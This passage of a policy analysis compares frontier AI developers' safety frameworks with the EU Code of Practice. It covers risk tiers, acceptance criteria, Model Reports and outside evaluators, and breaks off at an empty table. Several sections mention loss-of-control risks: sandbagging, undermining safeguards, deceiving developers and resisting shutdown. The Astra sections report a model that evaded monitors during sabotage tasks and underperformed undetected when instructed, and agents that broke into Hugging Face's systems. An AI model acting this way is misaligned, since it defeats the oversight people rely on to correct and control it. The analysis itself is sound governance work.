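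These risks can also occur separately. A model might do the work of an entire research laboratory while following every instruction it received. Anthropic would still be worried, and warns in its policy that very fast progress could upset the global balance of power and bring on the other threats sooner. A model might also deceive its developers or resist being shut down long before it could replace their research staff. A company that tested only for research ability could miss this deception or resistance.

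A threshold for AI research therefore only partly matches the Code. Microsoft's "advanced autonomy" category is broader, and Anthropic now has separate thresholds for misaligned AI and automated research.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks self-improvement, but the abilities closest to the Code's definition of loss of control are in a second list, called "Research Categories". These include undermining safeguards, autonomous replication and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). When OpenAI introduced the list in April 2025, it was still developing threat models and tests for these abilities. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework now has loss-of-control tiers based on how autonomous a model is, how well it can deceive, and whether it could take unauthorised action. OpenAI still calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement.

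### Chemical, biological and nuclear risk

A chemical and biological category doesn't cover nuclear risk. Knowing how to culture a pathogen doesn't help someone obtain fissile material, and a test of one kind of knowledge reveals little about the other.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses the full CBRN heading, but the second and third of its three tiers refer only to biological and chemical threats. OpenAI says that much of the expertise needed for a nuclear weapon is classified, that the materials and equipment are hard to get, and that nobody can study the problem fully outside a classified setting. It promises further research and talks with national security bodies. Cohere excludes nuclear and radiological risks, along with autonomy, because it considers the methods for studying their likelihood immature.

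OpenAI has good reasons to put biology first. They support a finding that the nuclear risk from today's models is low, but the Code still calls for a signatory to analyse that risk before reaching such a finding. Because the Code lists CBRN as a single risk, a signatory could argue that tiers written for biology formally satisfy the duty to have tiers. It would still be hard to justify having no nuclear scenario, since the Code's definition of CBRN risk names nuclear attacks.

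Version 2.2 of Anthropic's voluntary policy had thresholds for all four kinds of weapon, but version 3.4 has them for only two. The company's nuclear and radiological commitments are now in the Frontier Compliance Framework.

### The dispute over manipulation

OpenAI tracked persuasion as a risk until April 2025, when it removed the category from its Preparedness Framework. Under the original framework, it had promised not to release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk (Fortune, 2025). Its recent models had already reached "medium" for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), so a rating one level higher could have blocked a release. The timing made the decision easy to criticise, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI was trying to avoid such a block. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that the company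 was downgrading and excluding key risks. Other experts praised the update for its clearer categories and attention to newer threats such as autonomous replication.

In its announcement, OpenAI explained more clearly where it would deal with persuasion than why it had moved the risk. It pointed to its Model Spec (a document on how its models should behave), its limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

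The criteria for a Tracked Category may be part of the reason. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Propaganda usually works slowly, and its opponents can answer it, so persuasion could fail the last criterion. But Stelling and colleagues point out that OpenAI doesn't explain which criteria the excluded risks fail.

A year later, OpenAI argued more clearly in its Frontier Governance Framework that monitoring after release addresses many manipulation risks better than testing before it. This view is reasonable for influence operations. Each message may be an ordinary paragraph about an election, and the harm comes from an operator who posts thousands of them under false names. No test of the model will reveal that operator, but monitoring accounts might.

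The argument is weaker for other kinds of manipulation. The Code's definition includes personalised targeting and attempts to influence high-stakes decision-makers, where a single long conversation could be enough to cause harm. A developer can test for this before release by measuring how far people change their minds after talking to the model. OpenAI leaves these cases out and concentrates on coordinated campaigns. Monitoring also detects a campaign only after it has begun, and the Code requires testing as well as monitoring.

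Anthropic left persuasion out of its 2025 policy for a different reason. After consulting experts, it concluded that the capability was "not yet sufficiently understood". A threshold based on poor measurements could hold back a harmless model or give false reassurance about a dangerous one. But the Code's recitals invoke the precautionary principle particularly for risks on which there are too little scientific data for a complete assessment. On that view, signatories can't use poor understanding as a reason to leave manipulation out, and should instead study it and allow a wide margin for error.

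By contrast, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, lists harmful manipulation as a form of misuse alongside CBRN and cyber risks. Google DeepMind explains briefly that it chose the risks based on "early research" into which areas were most likely to lead to severe harm, and the Future of Life Institute found no description of a formal method behind the choice. The decision to include manipulation shows that a leading developer considered a threshold for it workable, but does little to settle whether the risk belongs alongside biological weapons.

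The main argument for including manipulation is that one model can talk to millions of people at once and adapt its approach to each of them. The Code's drafters were concerned about the effect on democratic processes and fundamental rights. The strongest objection is about severity, since an engineered pandemic could kill millions of people, while the worst effects of manipulation are harder to specify and to trace to a model. This objection is stronger under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, than under the AI Act, which also counts serious effects on rights and society.

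OpenAI and Anthropic still leave manipulation out of the priorities they choose for themselves. It is not among the Tracked Categories in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework or the thresholds in Anthropic's current policy. The rules that Anthropic proposed for governments in June 2026 cover biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Both companies include manipulation in the documents they wrote to meet legal requirements, though Anthropic may have added it late. In the December 2025 post about California's law that announced its compliance framework, Anthropic listed the other three risks but not manipulation. Most likely, both companies cover manipulation in these documents because of the Code and still do not consider it a priority.

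## Deciding when a risk is acceptable

A signatory that has identified and analysed a risk must decide whether to accept it. Measure 4.1 requires it to have criteria for that decision, and Measure 4.2 allows it to go ahead with the model only if the risks meet those criteria.

Most developer frameworks have capability thresholds, but these are only part of what a company needs to decide whether a risk is acceptable. Suppose a framework requires filters on a model's answers once the model can help a novice make a known biological weapon. That threshold determines when the company needs the filters, but acceptance criteria also have to specify how often the filters can fail before the model becomes too dangerous to release.

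### What Measure 4.1 requires

The Code's text, in the Future of Life Institute's edition, requires a signatory to do the following in its EU Framework:

- define tiers for each risk, based on what a model can do. The company may add other measures, such as the model's tendencies or an estimate of the risk. The tiers must be measurable, and there must be at least one that the model hasn't reached;
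- describe how it will use the tiers to decide whether each risk is acceptable, and whether the overall risk is;
- justify why this method keeps the risks acceptable.

A company must use tiers for the four specified risks: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. For other risks, it may use different criteria only if tiers don't suit the risk.

Because there must always be an unreached tier, a company has to plan for models more dangerous than the one it is assessing. Measure 1.1 requires it to outline the safeguards it would need at each tier. For each risk with tiers, it must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys or forecasts made with other developers, but the company must explain its assumptions and uncertainties.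 A company that expects to have such a model in six to twelve months knows roughly how long it has to build the next set of safeguards.

When the company applies its criteria, it must add a safety margin. The margin has to allow for capabilities that improve after the assessment, for tests that missed some of what the model can do, and for safeguards that users get around or the model subverts. The Code also mentions the accuracy of similar past assessments. It doesn't set a size for the margin, which only has to be appropriate for the risk.

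Suppose a tier begins where a model completes 50% of the steps in a simulated attack, and a new model completes 42%. If better tools have typically raised such scores by ten percentage points in the months after release, a company applying a margin should treat the new model as having already reached the tier.

If a risk is unacceptable, the company's options under Measure 4.2 include restricting the model's use more tightly, withholding it, or recalling it if it is already on the market. If governments or other outsiders have a say in whether the company proceeds, its framework must describe how.

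### What the companies had before the Code

CSET found that almost no company had defined an acceptable level of risk, but some companies did have rules for deciding whether to accept a risk. All three policies in METR's August 2024 comparison had capability thresholds and conditions for halting development and deployment.

OpenAI used to have a rule, described by Fortune, against releasing anything above "medium" risk. This was the simplest form of acceptance criterion, a graded scale with a maximum. OpenAI removed the "low" and "medium" grades in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework because, it said, they had played no part in its day-to-day decisions. It may now release a model with "High" capability if the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

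The frameworks mostly lacked a way to tell when safeguards were sufficient. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company should first state the greatest risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. It should then use that limit to set paired, measurable thresholds for a model's dangerous abilities and for how effective the safeguards must be at each level of ability. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining such a limit. Many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. A company that doesn't state its limit still accepts some level of risk through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders can't easily see what that level is or when it rises.

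A rule for overall risk, a safety margin and a forecast of the next tier were also uncommon, and none of them is among the nine elements that METR drew from the earliest policies. But there were partial precedents. Google DeepMind had early-warning evaluations, which are meant to sound an alert before a model reaches a dangerous level. In its 2023 trial framework, OpenAI assigned its Preparedness team to forecast risks, but the results went into reports for an internal advisory group.

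Before 2025, companies commonly had thresholds and rules about what to do when a model crossed them, so the claim that acceptance criteria were missing is too broad. But companies rarely stated how much risk could remain after they followed those rules, how the risks added up or how large a margin they left for error.

The three leading developers have all changed their frameworks since the Code came out.

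| Company | In force when the Code appeared (July 2025) | Changes since |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2: capability thresholds, each with required safeguards, and a pledge to pause training if safeguards fell short | Version 3.0 (February 2026) dropped the pledge. Version 3.4 (July 2026) has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research. A separate Frontier Compliance Framework covers legal duties. |
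| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2: High and Critical thresholds in three categories | The Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) has three tiers each for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control. OpenAI announced a rewrite of the Preparedness Framework in August 2026. |
| Google DeepMind | The version before 3.0: Critical Capability Levels | Version 3.0 (September 2025) describes how the company decides whether a risk is acceptable. Version 3.1 (April 2026) adds Tracked Capability Levels in some domains. |

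Google DeepMind moved closest to the Code's wording. It announced version 3.0 of its framework two months after the Code came out and promised "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" (Google DeepMind, 2025). The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the Code had some influence. Misalignment remained an exception because it had no explicit acceptance criteria.

According to METR, version 2.2 of Anthropic's safety framework had two capability thresholds for CBRN weapons. A model reached the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use such a weapon, and the higher one if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. Anthropic wrote that the safeguards for each threshold were "intended to mitigate risk to acceptable levels". This makes the safeguards' purpose clear but doesn't give readers a way to check whether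 they achieve it.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels, part by part

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework can be tested more fully, because it was in force when the Code appeared and one of the company's models has since reached the framework's top level. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automatically finding useful software flaws and writing code to exploit them.

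A model reaches Critical if, with suitable tools and no human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. A model also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

The table compares the framework, as it stood in July 2025, with each part of Measure 4.1 and with the forecast in Measure 1.1.

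| Requirement | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework 2 | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers based on capabilities | High and Critical for biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement | partly: no tiers for manipulation, nuclear risk or loss of control as a whole |
| Measurable tiers | Automated tests with scores set in advance, then a "holistic judgment" | partly |
| At least one unreached tier | OpenAI had no model at Critical | yes, where it had tiers |
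| Rule for each risk | At High, adequate safeguards before release; at Critical, during development as well | yes, where it had tiers |
| Rule for overall risk | none | no |
| Justification | Describes the harm behind each threshold, but not how much risk may remain | partly |
| Safety margin | Treats test results as a lower bound on what the model can do | partly |
| Forecast of the next tier | none | no |

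It is debatable whether the tiers are measurable. OpenAI decides in advance which test scores would suggest a model has crossed a threshold, but it doesn't publish those scores in the framework, and it bases its final decision on all the evidence. The definitions also depend on phrases such as "reasonably hardened". The online commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the High threshold for cyber "pretty vague" and said that Critical sounded "extremely high".

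The Critical threshold for self-improvement is easier to check. A model could reach it, for example, by speeding up research enough that OpenAI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it needed in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator. The acceleration would have been under way for months before anyone could confirm it, so even a measurable threshold can give little warning.

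OpenAI comes closer to an acceptance criterion in its rules on safeguards. For each safeguard, it promises to choose a measure of how well the safeguard works and a level it has to reach. These are much like the paired thresholds that Stelling and colleagues recommend. But OpenAI sets the levels separately for each deployment, and its framework has no general standard for them, whereas the Code requires a company to describe and justify its criteria. The same online commentary approved of the general direction of the safeguards against misuse but found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

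OpenAI's framework has no rule for judging overall risk, although the company recognises that risks can interact. It warns that a model with strong cyber skills and the ability to act alone for long periods might get around OpenAI's monitoring, which would make every other risk harder to control. It therefore requires extra safeguards against misaligned behaviour. Under the Code, developers should also have a way to decide whether several risks, each acceptable alone, are still acceptable together.

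OpenAI builds a safety margin into its testing to allow for errors. It tests versions of a model that almost never refuse a request, and gives them the best tools available. If a model may be sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), the company either finds a test that overcomes this or assumes a cautious upper bound on the model's abilities. OpenAI doesn't specify how far the safeguards should exceed the minimum in case some fail.

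OpenAI's framework used to have a tier for something close to manipulation. As thezvi pointed out, the first version, from 2023, included a Critical threshold for persuasion, which a model would reach if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their interests. Nothing required such a tier at the time, and OpenAI removed it three months before the Code made such tiers compulsory for signatories.

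OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 filled some of these gaps. OpenAI added a lower tier for cyber and CBRN risks and defined three tiers for loss of control. It also promised "appropriate safety margins," such as treating a model as having crossed a threshold when the company can't rule that out. The document still has no separate rule for overall risk and no forecasts, although the full version may contain them.

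### Astra reaches the top level

OpenAI applied this kind of margin to Astra, a model it was developing in the summer of 2026. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded from preliminary tests on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. It therefore tightened security, began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, and paused any internal activity with the model that didn't yet meet the stricter controls.

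OpenAI designated Astra Critical for cybersecurity after getting proof on 1 September. Astra was the first of its models to reach that level in any category. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model had scored 100% on a public test of writing exploits for known flaws. Since Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws while taking it. In separate tests by experts, Astra broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user account.

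In the same announcement, OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk, and it released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra. It had trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests, added monitoring that can stop unauthorised actions, and limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. The monitoring had a compute overhead of about 20%, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

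This sequence resembles Measure 4.2, because OpenAI suspected that the risk was too high, restricted its work, added safeguards, and went ahead only after assessing the model again. It is harder to tell whether the risk was acceptable at the end. In a test of attempts to trick the models into cyber misuse, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, and OpenAI relies on further layers of defence to catch what the model doesn't refuse. But OpenAI published no limit beforehand, so nobody outside the company knows what figure it would have considered too low.

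OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra could do badly on evaluations without detection when testers instructed it to, and that it sometimes evaded the company's monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions, so these results concern what the model can do under instruction, not what it usually does. Even so, a developer that might miss deliberate underperformance should allow a wider safety margin when it uses test results to conclude that a model is below a threshold. For Astra, this matters most for the biological and self-improvement thresholds, because OpenAI already places it at the top level for cyber.

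### No public tier above Critical

Measure 4.1 requires at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. OpenAI's public documents no longer contain such a tier for cyber offence. The highest level in the Preparedness Framework is Critical, and the highest in the Frontier Governance Framework is Tier 3, which has almost the same wording as Critical.

A model reaches Critical, the top tier, if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws or devise new kinds of attack. OpenAI could reply that most of its published evidence concerns the first condition, but meeting that one is enough. If Astra doesn't meet the second, OpenAI could make that condition a separate tier, which would again give the scale a level that hasn't been reached. The unredacted EU Framework may already contain a fourth tier, but nothing in the public summary suggests one.

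Because of this gap, a successor to Astra could be far better at cyberattacks and still be in the same tier, so OpenAI would have no threshold for judging when Astra's safeguards had become inadequate. The forecast in Measure 1.1 would also serve no purpose, because OpenAI would have no next tier to forecast.

OpenAI foresaw part of this problem in April 2025, when it wrote that it expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached Critical. The framework also required OpenAI to halt further development at that level until it had specified safeguards that would meet a "Critical standard". Neither the update nor the halt went quite as planned. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after the first warning about Astra, OpenAI said it was still rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.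 Two weeks later, OpenAI designated and approved Astra under the existing version.

OpenAI didn't stop development completely either. After its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. It then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls and restarted a large training run for future versions on 28 August. OpenAI kept to its rule if those controls met the Critical standard it had promised, but outsiders can't check this because the framework doesn't define that standard.

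No rewritten framework appears to have come out by early December 2026, but OpenAI had changed how it decides whether to proceed. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before its release. It also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system's risk is acceptable. The company was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

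These steps fit Measure 4.2 well, since the Code also covers development and internal use. A safety case could provide the detailed justification that a signatory must include in its Model Report. But reviews don't replace the missing tier, because they depend on what OpenAI's staff decide when they see a particular model. A tier commits the company before it knows what the model can do or how much a delay would cost.

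### Anthropic's pause pledge

While OpenAI added stopping points, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause training if safeguards fell short. It made the change in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies more on published safety goals and regular risk reports.

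Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one company might make the world less safe. If a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace of development, and the one that stopped falls behind in the research needed to make advanced models safe. This argument is strongest when competitors are close behind and have weaker safeguards. But any company in a tight race can use it, including a careless one. Stelling and colleagues warn that when companies measure risk relative to their competitors, standards could decline across the industry.

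Measure 4.2 has no exception for competition. Suppose Anthropic found that its next model posed an unacceptable risk and that a rival was a few months from building something similar. Anthropic could continue under version 3.0, but as a signatory of the Code it would have to make the risk acceptable first. Version 3.0 can't satisfy Measure 4.2 by itself, so Anthropic needs a stricter rule in its Frontier Compliance Framework, or in the version of it that the AI Office sees.

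OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also has an exception, a "marginal risk" clause under which OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must confirm that the rival has done so, judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival. This is narrower than Anthropic's exception because it applies only after a rival has acted and still requires some safeguards. Meta's "uniquely enable" test is also a comparison with what already exists.

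A company might try to fit such comparisons into Measure 4.1 by arguing that its model adds little risk if an equally dangerous one is already available. The Code's wording makes this difficult because it refers to risks "stemming from the model", which a competitor's model doesn't reduce. Commitment 4 also has no exemption for such cases, although the drafters wrote one into Commitment 6, on security, for models less capable than one that anybody can download.

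The Code also partly solves the problem Anthropic describes, because a developer that stops loses less ground to competitors if they are under the same duty to stop. But this works only among signatories, and Meta and the leading Chinese developers haven't signed. A signatory under competitive pressure could also relax its own criteria to avoid having to pause.

Both companies have slowed down without an outside order. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 and said that this put it at a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The delay shows that Anthropic is still willing to wait, but without the pledge, outsiders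 have less basis for predicting when it will.

### Whether anyone can measure the risk

Some developers doubt that the science can yet support criteria as exact as Measure 4.1 seems to require. In a passage quoted by METR, Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds because they allow flexibility while understanding of these risks is still "nascent and evolving". OpenAI makes a similar point about manipulation. There is no record of AI-enabled pandemics from which to calculate a probability. A precise figure could be little more than a guess, and could also encourage a company to train its models to pass the test.

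Measure 3.4 of the Code requires a company to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but it may do so in words. The Code's own examples include a score such as "moderate" or "critical", and a grid that rates both probability and impact, such as an unlikely event with a high impact. A company may also give a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros, but it doesn't have to.

This answers the complaint about false precision, but only for estimates of risk. Tiers must still be measurable, which is more realistic than measuring risk because tiers describe what a model can do. A developer can test whether a model breaks into a browser, but not how likely it is to contribute to a disaster. OpenAI's work on Astra shows that such tests can settle a difficult case, but also that numbers alone aren't enough. Once Astra had scored 100% on the public test, that test could no longer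 distinguish it from a stronger model, and OpenAI needed new tests and expert judgement. Numerical thresholds like xAI's have the same limitation.

When risk estimates are given in words, two companies can both call a risk "moderate" and mean different things, and one company can change what it means from year to year. The Code partly guards against this by requiring a justification. A company could also define its words with examples, such as how many of a thousand misuse attempts would have to succeed to move a risk from "moderate" to "high".

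OpenAI has since called for measures that all developers would share. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes a proposal by OpenAI's leaders for a series of capability thresholds. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before crossing each one. The thresholds would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity also measures general ability, so it couldn't replace the separate tiers that the Code requires for each risk. For example, a model might predict text only slightly better than its predecessor but be far more capable of a cyberattack.

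## System cards and the Code's Model Reports

Commitment 7 requires a signatory that decides to go ahead with a model to explain that decision to the AI Office in a Model Report. The closest document companies already produced was the system card, which Google and xAI call a model card. Companies decide what goes into a system card, whereas the Code lists what a Model Report must contain, including samples of raw test output.

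### What a Model Report contains

The table summarises Measures 7.1 to 7.7 from the Future of Life Institute's edition of the chapter. The last column is a rough judgement of how often system cards included the same material before the Code.

| Measure | What the signatory provides | In earlier system cards |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 Description | Architecture, training, abilities and tendencies; how people use the model, including to build or oversee other models; the versions on offer; the principles it should follow, the topics it should refuse and its standing instructions | common, in less detail |
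| 7.2 Reasons for proceeding | A detailed justification for accepting the risks, with the safety margin; the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold; how the company reached its decision | rare |
| 7.3 Evidence | Risk scenarios and estimates; all relevant test results and how the company obtained them; at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation; safeguards and their limits; security measures; a six-month outlook | results and safeguards common; random samples and outlook rare |
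| 7.4 Outside reports | Available reports from independent evaluators and security reviewers, or the reason no independent evaluator took part | usually only a summary |
| 7.5 Wider changes | Developments that affect how developers should manage risk, such as a model whose reasoning people find harder to read | occasional |
| 7.6 Updates | A new version when the justification weakens, and at least every six months for the most capable models | rare |
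| 7.7 Delivery | Access for the AI Office, without redactions unless national security law requires them | no counterpart |

Measure 7.2 requires the biggest change in how developers report. In a Model Report, a developer has to explain why it considers the model's risks acceptable and state in advance what would invalidate that reasoning. In a system card, it could list scores and safeguards and leave readers to infer that it thought the risks acceptable. Suppose a developer accepts a model's cyber risk because its monitoring stops most misuse and the model can't finish an attack without an expert's help. It would have to list conditions that would undermine this reasoning, such as a reliable way around the monitoring or new tools that let the model work alone. If either appeared, the developer would have to update the report.

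Developers have often printed examples in their system cards, but they chose which ones to include. A random sample shows the AI Office what an ordinary test run looked like, so it can notice when a low score came from a broken tool or a refusal rather than a lack of ability.

Five samples reliably reveal only faults that affect a large share of runs. If a fault affects half of all runs, five random samples will include at least one faulty run 97% of the time. The chance falls to 41% if the fault affects one run in ten, and to about 5% if it affects one in a hundred. A 95% chance of catching a one-in-a-hundred fault would require about 300 samples. The Code allows for this by letting the AI Office ask for more samples.

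For the six-month outlook, the company describes the techniques and assets it intends to use to develop the model further, including other AI models. It also describes how future versions may differ in ability and behaviour, and what new safeguards it plans. Companies seldom published anything like this, probably because it would be useful to competitors. According to the Code's recitals, the AI Office will treat such plans as subject to change.

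A signatory must also update the report if the model's abilities or uses change materially, if a serious incident or near miss occurs, or if better tests cast doubt on the earlier ones. When the company itself changes the model, it must finish the new assessment and the update before releasing the change. A company can skip the six-month update for the most capable models if the model hasn't changed since the last report or if a more capable one will replace it within a month.

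### Who reads each document

The AI Office reads the full Model Report and must keep it confidential under the AI Act. As with the EU Framework, everyone else gets at most a summary, and only where necessary. A Model Report's summary must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment and the safeguards.

The Code doesn't prohibit companies from publishing more. Measure 7.7 lists "a publicly accessible link" as one way to deliver the Model Report, so a developer could publish the whole document and send the AI Office the link. A very good system card could therefore contain much of what a Model Report needs. A signatory can also refer to documents it has already given the AI Office, and cover several models in one report if readers couldn't understand one model's assessment without the others.

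A company normally has to send the AI Office its full Model Report by the day the model reaches the market. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the report may arrive up to 15 business days late. The company must still provide an interim version on time, with its reasons for proceeding and any wider changes in the risk landscape, but the test results behind those reasons can follow in the full report.

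### Late and missing cards

In the spring before the Code came out, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was already in use but had no model card. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported on 9 April that this appeared to break promises Google had made to the US government and at the Seoul summit. A Google DeepMind spokesperson said that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", an answer Fortune had first received a week earlier.

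Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) followed on 16 April. In it, Google said it would publish one detailed technical report per model family, after the 2.5 series became generally available, and separate reports on dangerous capabilities at regular intervals. An AI governance expert quoted in Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published* found the card meagre. He worried that one report per family might leave out versions fine-tuned by Google for uses such as coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original.

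Meta's card for Llama 4 drew similar criticism. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) found that Meta mentioned testing whether Llama 4 could automate cyberattacks but gave minimal detail and no figures. By then Google was giving much more detail on its cyber tests, and the institute credited it with reporting quantitative results and 50 challenges added to an earlier published set.

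OpenAI gave a different reason for not publishing a safety report on GPT-4.1. According to Fortune, the company said the model was "not a frontier model". xAI released Grok 4 without a model card but published one later. The *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, after the Code had appeared. It covers, among other things, how often the model answered harmful requests and how easily an attacker could hijack it when it worked as an agent.

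Under the Code, a signatory in Google's position would now have to give the AI Office a report, or at least an interim one, by the day of release. It would also have to reassess a fine-tuned version that differed materially from the original. But the Code sets no deadline for the public summary, so outsiders could still wait as long as they did in April 2025.

OpenAI's reason would still matter somewhat, because the Code reduces a company's duties for models that are no more dangerous than one it has already assessed. But the company would have to show this by comparing the models, and saying that a model was not at the frontier would not be enough.

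### "Similarly safe or safer" models

Appendix 2 of the Code sets out that comparison, which the company makes separately for each systemic risk. It starts with a safe reference model. To qualify, a model must either have been on the market before the Code was published, or have gone through the full risk process with an acceptable result and have its Model Report with the AI Office. The company must also know the reference model well, which in practice usually means having built it, and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

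The new model counts as similarly safe or safer if it passes three tests:

- the company foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen;
- the new model scores no higher on quick, state-of-the-art benchmarks of general ability and of abilities related to the risk, apart from negligible or harmless differences;
- the company knows of no other difference, for instance in safeguards, that would materially raise the risk.

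The company also has to allow a margin for errors in the comparison.

A model that passes needs no outside evaluation for that risk, and the company doesn't have to give independent evaluators free access to it after release. If it passes for every identified risk, the company doesn't have to make the six-month updates either. The company also doesn't have to publish a summary of the Model Report, but it must still write the report and justify the comparison there. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or do everything it skipped.

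The rule spares developers from repeating months of work on a small, cheap version of a model they have already tested. Its weakness is the provision for older models. Google could use Gemini 2.5 Pro as a reference because it was on the market before the Code, even though it never went through the Code's process. As flagship models improve, fewer will score low enough to benefit from such an old reference, but smaller models still could.

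Anthropic already publishes comparisons of this kind. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, supported a favourable assessment by noting that the model was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, whose misalignment risk the company had judged very low. An overall comparison wouldn't be enough under Appendix 2, because a model can be weaker in general and still be better at one dangerous task.

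Claude Opus 5.5, released two months later, shows why the Code treats each risk separately. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports chemical and biological abilities only modestly different from those of Claude Mythos 5.1, another Anthropic model. But Opus 5.5 equalled or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test reported. With results like these, a company might reasonably claim the exemption for biology, but it would struggle to do so for cyber if the improvement was material. Anthropic had outside evaluators test Opus 5.5, so it doesn't seem to have relied on an exemption for every risk.

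### Outside evaluators

Appendix 3.5 requires qualified, independent outsiders to evaluate a model for each systemic risk, in addition to the company's own tests. A company is exempt only if its model qualifies as similarly safe, or if it looks early and can't find anyone suitable. The Code suggests a public call open for 20 business days as one way to search. A company that goes ahead without outside evaluators must count their absence as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

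Evaluators need expertise in the particular risk, experience of testing models and good information security. They must also not depend on the developer financially, operationally or managerially. The Code doesn't rule out a fee, but an evaluator that earned most of its income from one developer would have trouble meeting this condition.

The company must give these evaluators the same kinds of support that Appendix 3.4 requires for the company's own testers. This includes computing power, engineering help and, where appropriate, the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The evaluators also need enough time, and the appendix gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of a period that suits most risks and methods.

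Twenty working days gives evaluators about four weeks to design tests, run them, fix what goes wrong and analyse the results. The figure is an example, not a minimum, so a shorter period may be fine for a familiar kind of test. A company that spends 20 working days on a public call for evaluators and then gives them 20 more for testing needs eight weeks before release, so it has to start looking for evaluators well before the model is finished.

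Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names Frontier Design and METR among the outside groups that tested the model before release. The system card reports that the results of external testing agreed with Anthropic's finding on automated AI research. This is useful evidence on that risk, but the Code also requires an outside evaluation for each of the other risks.

Signatories choose their own evaluators, and this appendix gives no government body a right to take part. Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that Anthropic didn't give the UK's AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators. The Code would allow both decisions if other qualified evaluators had tested Mythos 5.1. Measure 7.4 requires a company to explain its choice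 of evaluator, but only to the AI Office.

### Three releases of 2026 against the checklist

The table checks two releases from September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, against the less familiar items. The grades are based on the opening summaries of the two system cards and on other documents the companies published. "Open" means that these sources are inconclusive. It doesn't mean "absent", since an item may appear later in a card.

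| Item | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
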